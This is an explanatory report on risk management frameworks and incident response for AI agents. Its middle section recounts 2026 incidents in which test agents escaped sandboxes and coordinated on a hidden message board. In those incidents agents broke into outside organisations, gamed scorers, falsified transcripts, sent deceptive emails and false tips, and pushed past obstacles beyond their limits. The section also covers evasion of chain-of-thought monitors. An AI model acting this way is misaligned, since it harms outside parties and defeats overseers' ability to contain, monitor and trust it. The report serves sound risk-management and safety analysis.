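# Risk assessment, risk management and emergency response for AI agents

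## Why do AI agents need their own risk frameworks?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages, editing files or moving money. Risk management for agents means finding out what they could do wrong, limiting the damage in advance, and responding when something goes wrong anyway. Organisations have long done this for ordinary software. Since 2023 they have also had general frameworks for AI, which are written methods that an organisation applies to its own systems. In 2025 and 2026, governments, universities, industry groups and AI companies published frameworks specifically for agents.

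### An agent and its parts

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. When a supplier emails a bill, the agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order, enters it in the accounts and sends the money through the company's bank. A chatbot could tell a clerk whether the bill looks right, but the clerk would still have to pay it.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides a single agent into four components. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the bill and decides the next step. The instructions set the agent's role and limits, such as paying only approved suppliers and asking a manager before paying more than 5,000 euros. Tools connect the model to the outside world, here the mailbox, the accounts database and the bank's payment service. Memory holds what the agent has learned from earlier bills. Larger systems add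 sub-agents, so that one agent reads the bills, another looks for signs of fraud and another pays, while separate software coordinates them.

An agent's action space is everything it can do with its tools, permissions and connections. This is usually more than its instructions allow. Telling the invoice agent to stay under 5,000 euros doesn't change its action space, because it can still send a larger sum. If the bank enforces the limit, the action space becomes smaller.

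An "SI agent" in a US government document is an AI agent in the sense above. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, though AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

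### Risk, hazard and safeguard

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The invoice agent will probably pay some bill a day late, which costs little. It is much less likely to empty the company's account, but that could put the company out of business. Impact also depends on reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the action and at what cost. An honest supplier will return a double payment, but a fraudster will have moved the money within hours.

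Khoo and colleagues distinguish between failure modes, which are the ways a system goes wrong, and hazards, which are the harms that follow. They name three general failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource it relies on malfunctions. Their hazards include data breaches, disrupted services, fraud and physical or psychological harm to users. The distinction is useful because one hazard can have several causes. For example, money may reach the wrong account because the model misread a number, somebody planted false bank details in the bill, or the supplier database returned an old record. A company that records only "payment to wrong account" will not know which of these to fix.

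A safeguard, which many sources call a control, lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. Phoning the supplier whenever bank details change makes a misdirected payment less likely, while a daily cap on payments limits the loss if one happens. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Khoo and colleagues expect it to be significant for agents even after an organisation has applied several safeguards. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two abilities that each look harmless may be dangerous together. NIST warns that trying to eliminate residual risk can waste resources better spent on the worst risks, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

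Organisations keep a risk register, which lists each risk's cause, likelihood, impact, safeguards and owner. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how registers for individual systems can inform a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior managers can then compare the risk from a faulty agent with other risks to the business.

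### The incident-handling cycle

Registers deal with events that have not happened yet. For the ones that do happen, security teams follow a cycle that they developed for computer attacks. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance on the subject from 1991 to the latest revision of its incident-response guide in 2025. The version for agents appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies sort the practices into five stages:

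- **Prepare.** Limit what the agent can reach, build a way to stop it quickly, and rehearse.
- **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works.
- **Respond.** Collect evidence and shut the unwanted activity down.
- **Recover.** Confirm that the containment holds, and strengthen it, before the agent resumes work.
- **Report.** Coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

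For the invoice agent, preparation would include knowing how to revoke its bank credentials outside business hours. Response would mean revoking them and saving the logs before anyone restarts the system. Reporting comes last in the list, but it sometimes has to happen before recovery is complete, because a bank is more likely to recall a payment if someone reports it the same day.

### What the general frameworks ask for

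NIST published its voluntary AI framework in January 2023 for organisations of every size and sector, and is now revising it. The framework divides risk management into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes in detail. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. Under Map, it records what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and which parts come from other companies, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and records any risks it cannot measure. Under Manage, it acts on the results, starting with the most serious risks.

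The standards body ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. TÜV NORD, a certification company, points out that the standard concerns the organisation and does not specify how to design an individual AI system. A company that adopts it sets policies and objectives, monitors its performance, audits itself and keeps improving, much as it would under the older ISO standards for quality and information security. The consultancy EY counts 38 controls in the standard and notes that risk assessments and impact evaluations are mandatory. A customer can infer from a certificate that the supplier has a process for managing AI, but not that the supplier's invoice agent has a payment cap.

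Neither document excludes agents, and NIST's definition of an AI system even mentions "varying levels of autonomy". Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, object that the general frameworks are largely voluntary and that the EU's AI Act predates the spread of agents. The point about voluntariness is weak, since a voluntary framework could still suit agents and theirs is voluntary too. Their stronger example is the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on model risk, which they report explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. Khoo and colleagues probably have a better objection, which is that the general frameworks set out principles but leave readers to work out the specific technical measures. Those measures are the difficult part with agents, because several assumptions that held reasonably well for earlier systems hold less well for them.

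### Which assumptions agents strain

NIST's 2023 definition describes an AI system by its outputs, "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The natural test for such a system is how often its outputs are right, and a person usually has to act on a wrong output before it causes harm. But when the invoice agent makes a mistake, it may already have sent a payment. Assessors therefore need to know what the agent can do as well as how accurate it is, which is why Khoo and colleagues build their method around capabilities such as executing code or making business transactions.

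An agent's errors also carry forward, because it works in a loop where each step starts from the result of the one before. If it corrupts a supplier's record on Friday evening, it can misdirect every payment to that supplier until Monday. Liu and colleagues score this risk separately, rating isolated actions as low risk, chains of actions as medium and continuous autonomous loops as high. NIST foresaw part of the problem in 2023, when it included real-time monitoring and response times in its list of what to measure. But much of its framework relies on regular review, which suits a system whose mistakes have no effect until somebody reads its report.

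Delegation makes responsibility harder to trace. In its 2023 framework, NIST assigns duties to "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals, and already warned that whoever runs one part of a system often cannot see the rest. Agents can hand work to other agents in the middle of a task without a person making or noticing the handover. If a payment agent relies on another agent to check for fraud, it will act on the checker's errors. Liu and colleagues therefore give a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member.

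An agent can also respond differently to the same instruction on different days. It may process a thousand old invoices without a fault in testing and still do something new on the next one. Agents can be given the objective, repeatable tests that NIST asks for, but these only estimate how often an agent fails under the test conditions. NIST, NSA and CISA say that incidents with agents call for more than established cybersecurity practice because agents are unpredictable in this way and can act autonomously. They advise organisations to design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in it, which few companies would expect of their payroll software.

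None of these problems is entirely new. Trading programs have acted without review for decades, and human clerks delegate and behave inconsistently. But a trading program follows rules that its owner can inspect beforehand, and a clerk works slowly enough for a supervisor to step in. Agents combine the program's speed with the clerk's discretion, which weakens both safeguards.

### Control incidents and near misses

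Existing incident rules also had a gap, because they were written with attacks in mind. In US law a cybersecurity incident is, roughly, an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policy or the law. In October 2026 the three agencies defined a second kind of event, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches its operator's stated or implied limits. According to the agencies, a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, while a control incident originates with the AI system.

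An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders or move a machine without compromising any computer, and a team that looks only for break-ins could miss all of these. A control incident can also happen during development or testing, with no victim and no effect on anyone outside the organisation.

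The agencies had started from a broader idea. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating incidents where AI is the object of an attack from incidents where AI is the subject, meaning that its misuse or malfunction causes harm. The October definition drops the requirement of harm. It also leaves out misuse, because an agent that commits fraud at a criminal's direction has been instructed to do so. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice of the report on that workshop, still groups misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together.

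Attacks by outsiders are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material the agent will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. A fraudster might put "our bank details have changed" in white letters on a white invoice. If the agent then pays the fraudster, it has done something its owner never wanted, but under the agencies' definition it acted on instructions because it followed the attacker's. The agencies therefore do not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident, and they handle a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

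Attacks on an agent and the agent's own failures require different responses. After an attack, responders can look for the attacker, close the route and warn other likely targets. When an agent exceeds its limits unprompted, there is no attacker to shut out, and other copies of the same model may do the same thing in similar circumstances, so the model's developer has to be involved. NIST covers attacks in a separate taxonomy, and in November it opened a draft on attacks against agentic systems for comment (NIST, 2026). In the first hour of an incident, though, an accounts department that knows only that money has gone should stop the agent whatever the cause. The risk register should also include both manipulation by outsiders and the agent's own failures.

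A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have. Say the invoice agent cannot get approval for a bill of 12,000 euros, so it prepares three payments of 4,000, each below the limit. If a clerk notices before any money leaves, the company has had a near miss and has learned that its limit is easy to get around. If the payments go out, it has had a control incident, provided that the breach counts as "significant". The agencies have left the scoring of severity to future work. By contrast, the older definition already counts an event that "imminently" endangers a system as a cybersecurity incident. A company that uses one rule to count both control incidents and cybersecurity incidents will therefore get figures of little use.

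### Who writes the frameworks, and for whom

Governments write both for industry and for their own officials. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, wrote its framework for the examiners who inspect banks' use of AI and agents. Khoo and Foo, of the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech, and Lee, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wrote theirs for the central team that oversees AI within an organisation. Liu and colleagues, from the Responsible AI Institute and Imperial College London, address risk officers, developers and regulators. These last two frameworks are both called ARC but have little else in common.

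In a comparison of four frameworks, Khoo and colleagues describe the guidance from OWASP, an industry group for software security, as meant for security engineers and teams that attack and defend systems in exercises. Google's is for security chiefs and people who build agents inside companies. The firm with the invoice agent trains no models and may have no security engineers, so the two ARC frameworks are closer to its needs than the US practices, which are meant for the developers of the model its agent uses.

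## What went wrong in 2026, and how well was it handled?

The best-documented control incidents of 2026 happened at the companies that build AI agents, mostly during tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each found that its agents had broken into the computers of organisations that were not involved in the tests. Both companies later published what their staff had noticed and when, so outsiders can compare their responses with the incident-handling cycle.

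### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems, to learn which safeguards to add. In one such test, ExploitGym, an agent tries to break into software through a particular weakness. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet. During these tests, OpenAI turns off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because they would hide what the model can do.

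In July 2026, agents taking this test escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and the rest to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's report gives the following dates.

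| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the 27 June alert |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | −32 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 0 |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and responders find that agents have taken control of it | 7–8 |
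| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 10 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 19 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 22 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | 23 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 24 |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model | 28 |

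OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which seems fair. The alert that finally exposed the agents came six days after the intrusion had ended, and it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems rather than Hugging Face.

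That alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI was much quicker to report the incident, telling Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later. Shutting the model down took longer, because a company can only halt a model quickly if it knows everywhere the model is running. By 23 July staff had reported that nothing was still running on that family of models, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had since found.

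### Why the earlier signals did not stop it

On 12 May, an agent in training could not complete a task because it could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking for the file on an internal service that supplies agents with software. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some of them were also using the service to access the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw the messages and the internet access, but OpenAI does not say what the team did about them. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered.

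On 27 June responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test. They found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason. The agents' task was to attack software, so the activity may have looked like strong performance, which would be a problem for any test of this kind. Stopping that test alone would not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. But it might have led someone to ask why supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other.

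The response on 5 July was competent by the ordinary standards of computer security. OpenAI took the service offline, saved its data, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and reported one to the software's developer. But it treated the event as a software flaw and did not remove the agents' motive. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

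The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents got through it to the internet, and they had a new message board running the same day. Under practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published three months later, organisations should confirm that containment holds before an agent resumes work. OpenAI's checks were enough to block the old routes, but the agents found a different one.

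OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and flags anything suspicious. But it had used this software mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

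The new response rules probably matter more. OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its monitors is false. On 27 June, the test kept running even though the responders knew the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

### What the outside investigators could establish

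OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. They sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

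Redwood Research (2026), which published the same investigation, reports that 533 agents were active on the board during the attack and that over 90% of them quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group. Stopping only a few agents would probably have achieved little.

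The attack faded on 12 July because many runs ended, including those of every identified coordinator. The investigators could not establish why so many ended then. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot count this as containment.

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks. According to METR, within hours of finding each other the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were worried about a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive for the attack.

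The investigators did not assess how OpenAI handled the emergency. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The evidence about missed signals therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The evidence was also limited. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what an agent reasoned and did. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors see, so OpenAI and the investigators may be describing different records. Either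 way, responders should keep logs where an agent cannot alter them.

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

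### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next. It sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July, reached two of them, and published its findings on 30 July. A week from search to publication is fast, but the earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it reached had noticed anything in the meantime.

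All three took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Each exercise asked Claude to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but somebody had configured the environment wrongly and it did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took user data and deleted records.
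- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic used an AI agent to help select the runs for its review, and the agent missed a batch. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, which might have prevented the incident, but a flaw in the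 test kept it from quitting. It then broke into an outside system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information, stopping only when its computing budget ran out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, though it depended on a Claude model recognising the misconduct of other Claude models. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year.

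Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been wrong about its surroundings. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it could do harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

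Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The same bias can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI's plans rely heavily on this kind of monitoring. However, Anthropic found that a separate monitor, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, reliably catches such behaviour.

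Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review.

Before restarting its tests, Anthropic added the blocking monitor and moved the riskiest tests into stronger sandboxes. It also asked its partners to check that every task has a solution, and to phrase restrictions as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions. OpenAI had made much narrower repairs before restarting its tests two days after the July outage. But Anthropic had been no better prepared than OpenAI. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer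 of defence, and that its security drive in the spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

### Incidents at other organisations

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also broke into a real website during Irregular's exercises. The models had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the website had the same name as a fictional company. Two competing developers had the same kind of incident because they used the same supplier. This is a small example of correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. Scientific American reported in August that a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company.

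The quickest documented response came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems during a cybersecurity test, and they contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI had taken five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July to begin stopping its tests. However, AISI's hour starts at discovery, so it does not show how long the agents had already been active. AISI had run the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to Axios, these included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails.

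### False forms on government websites

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October involved no break-in. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude used the site's form to say it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

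CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event, which the police had not known about. The police's spam filter was the only safeguard that worked. If it had let the message through, a detective could have spent those weeks on a false lead.

Claude also applied for US visas. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that agents filled out applications on the State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that there were 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when they were discovered.

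The August dates are awkward for Anthropic because by then it had already found its first three incidents and suspended its cybersecurity tests, but agents doing ordinary tasks on the web evidently remained online. The company had looked for the kind of failure it already knew about. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and began to change its training.

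### Badly secured tests or badly behaved models?

One explanation for the incidents is that the companies secured their test environments badly. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, and it still believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's experiments partly support this explanation. When the company gave its models the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If this explanation is right, the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use, and the remedy is better sandboxes.

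AISI's incident is the hardest to explain in this way. Anthropic reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model did not need an accidental opening to do harm. AISI might have been unwise to let a model with reduced safeguards onto the open internet, but that doesn't explain what the model did with the access.

Comparing models in the same environment also suggests that the environment does not fully explain the harmful behavior. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

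Some evidence suggests that the behaviour comes from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Before that training, the model did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI similarly found in its records that the research model had been rewarded during training for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended, and that this happened more often as training went on.

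Both companies therefore ended up blaming their models as well as their test environments. This conclusion is more credible because it reflects badly on their own products. But Anthropic also cites the incidents in its case for slowing AI development across the industry, so the finding partly serves its interests.

Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) describes press reports of a similar case. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant reportedly altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The harm was trivial, but it happened outside a test environment.

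In most of these cases the agent met an obstacle, such as an unsolvable task, an unreachable target or a booking rule, and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence, and customers want a good deal of it because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. Developers can try to train a model to stop when it should, but a company that only uses the model has to assume that its agent will sometimes push past an instruction, and work out how much damage the agent could do with its access.

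## How do you decide how risky a particular agent is?

Most organisations lack the resources to review every agent fully, so they sort agents into risk tiers, usually low, medium and high, and give the top tier the most scrutiny before it goes into use. To assign a tier, an assessor chooses which properties of the agent to look at and combines them into one rating. Published methods mostly agree on the properties, but some ways of combining them can make an agent that could empty a bank account look harmless.

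### What the agent can do, and how freely

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a good list of the properties. IMDA launched the framework in January and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

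IMDA begins with the agent's action space and autonomy. Action space depends on whether the agent's tools reach only a sandbox, the organisation's own systems or outside services, and whether the agent can change data there or only read it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that follows a fixed procedure decides less than one told to use its judgement. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every step, approves the significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just observes. The invoice agent is at the third level because it needs a manager's approval only above 5,000 euros.

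An agent's autonomy and the size of its action space can vary independently. An agent that diagnoses faults by searching any file without approval, but cannot edit anything, has a lot of autonomy and a small action space. An agent that can edit files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step, has little autonomy and a large action space. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have a very large action space, because they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same machine.

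IMDA then lists the factors that affect impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, what it can change in those outside systems, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, whether another company runs the agent, and the complexity of the whole system. Access to outside systems is on both lists because it lets the agent leak data or overload someone else's service, and because the agent will read material from strangers, who may have planted instructions in it.

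The framework has no scoring formula, so companies have to supply their own. One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a software company that replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% went into the middle tier, where the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

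Dayos therefore assigns tiers to tasks rather than to whole agents. This is often more useful because the same invoice agent could file bills unsupervised and still need approval to change a supplier's bank details. However, the result depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime.

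The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels get an AI impact assessment. MSD has not yet enabled the highest levels. It is first installing software that enforces its policies while the agent runs.

### Severe risks in the Berkeley profile

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. The profile adds guidance on agents to each of the four functions in NIST's framework. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the main additions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies on which decisions an agent may take, which tools it may use and whether it may set its own sub-goals. Under Measure, it tests groups of agents together and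 under bad conditions, such as partial system failures.

The center grades autonomy from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. The scale has two more levels than IMDA's, but both measure how much a person still does.

The bigger difference is in the harms they consider. The center's most severe category is loss of control, which covers agents that act faster than monitors can respond, undermine shutdown or containment, obtain resources and spread on their own, or modify themselves. The center also considers whether agents could automate parts of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. An assessor using IMDA's factors would catch some of this indirectly, through autonomy and outside access, but could approve an agent without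 ever considering whether it might resist being stopped. OpenAI's agents got around its containment in July, so the risk is no longer hypothetical for companies that train or test powerful models. Someone assessing the invoice agent would mostly need to ask the model's developer about it.

The center also lists deceptive alignment, in which a model misrepresents its intentions to pass an evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will at work, and good test results are then weak evidence that an agent is unlikely to cause harm. An agent's action space is a safer basis for its risk tier, since an agent without bank credentials cannot make a payment however it behaved in testing.

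### The TrustX classification, step by step

The TrustX framework from Liu and colleagues, which they published in July 2026, turns similar properties into a calculation:

1. The assessor records what the agent is for and picks one of seven types, such as knowledge assistant, coding assistant or transaction agent.
2. A checklist establishes how agentic the system is, for example whether it pursues a goal, works in repeated cycles and has a defined point at which it stops.
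3. The assessor picks an autonomy level according to the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) or observer (L5).
4. The assessor scores twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high), leaving out any that do not apply.
5. The software calculates the average score and notes the highest one.
6. Any score of 3, or autonomy level L5, puts the agent in Tier 3. Otherwise any score of 2, or an average of at least 1.5, puts it in Tier 2. An agent reaches Tier 1 only if every score is 1.
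7. A final checklist covers matters such as personal data and credit decisions.

Only steps 3 to 6 affect the tier. The checklist in step 7 helps select the safeguards, which also become stricter with each tier. Tier 1 calls for basics such as documentation and audit logs, and Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch. Tier 3 adds outside validation and possibly board approval.

Liu and colleagues describe a weighting formula but publish no separate weights for the dimensions, and their average counts all of them equally. They keep the average because they believe it separates low from medium risk, but it never changes the result. Under their rules the highest score determines the tier, and an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or above. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 can also lift an agent from low to medium risk in "borderline"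 cases, a term Liu and colleagues do not define.

The method has an extension for coding assistants, because they produce software that other people will run and often have direct access to a company's systems. The extension replaces the checklist in step 2 with 20 capabilities, such as generating tests or querying databases. It also adds 20 risk factors, including leaked passwords, invented software packages and modes that skip permission checks. The assessor also picks one of four deployment models, which range from a tool that only suggests the next line of code to an agent connected to live systems. These additions help the assessor choose honest scores and suitable safeguards, but they are not part of the calculation.

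### Why one severe score should not average away

Suppose an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 5 on six dimensions of risk. The agent can make irreversible payments, so it gets a 5 for reversibility, but it gets a 1 on the other five. Its mean score is only 1.67. A second agent that scores 2 on every dimension has a mean of 2, so averaging ranks it as riskier than the first. A rule based on the highest score gives the first agent a 5 and puts it in the top tier.

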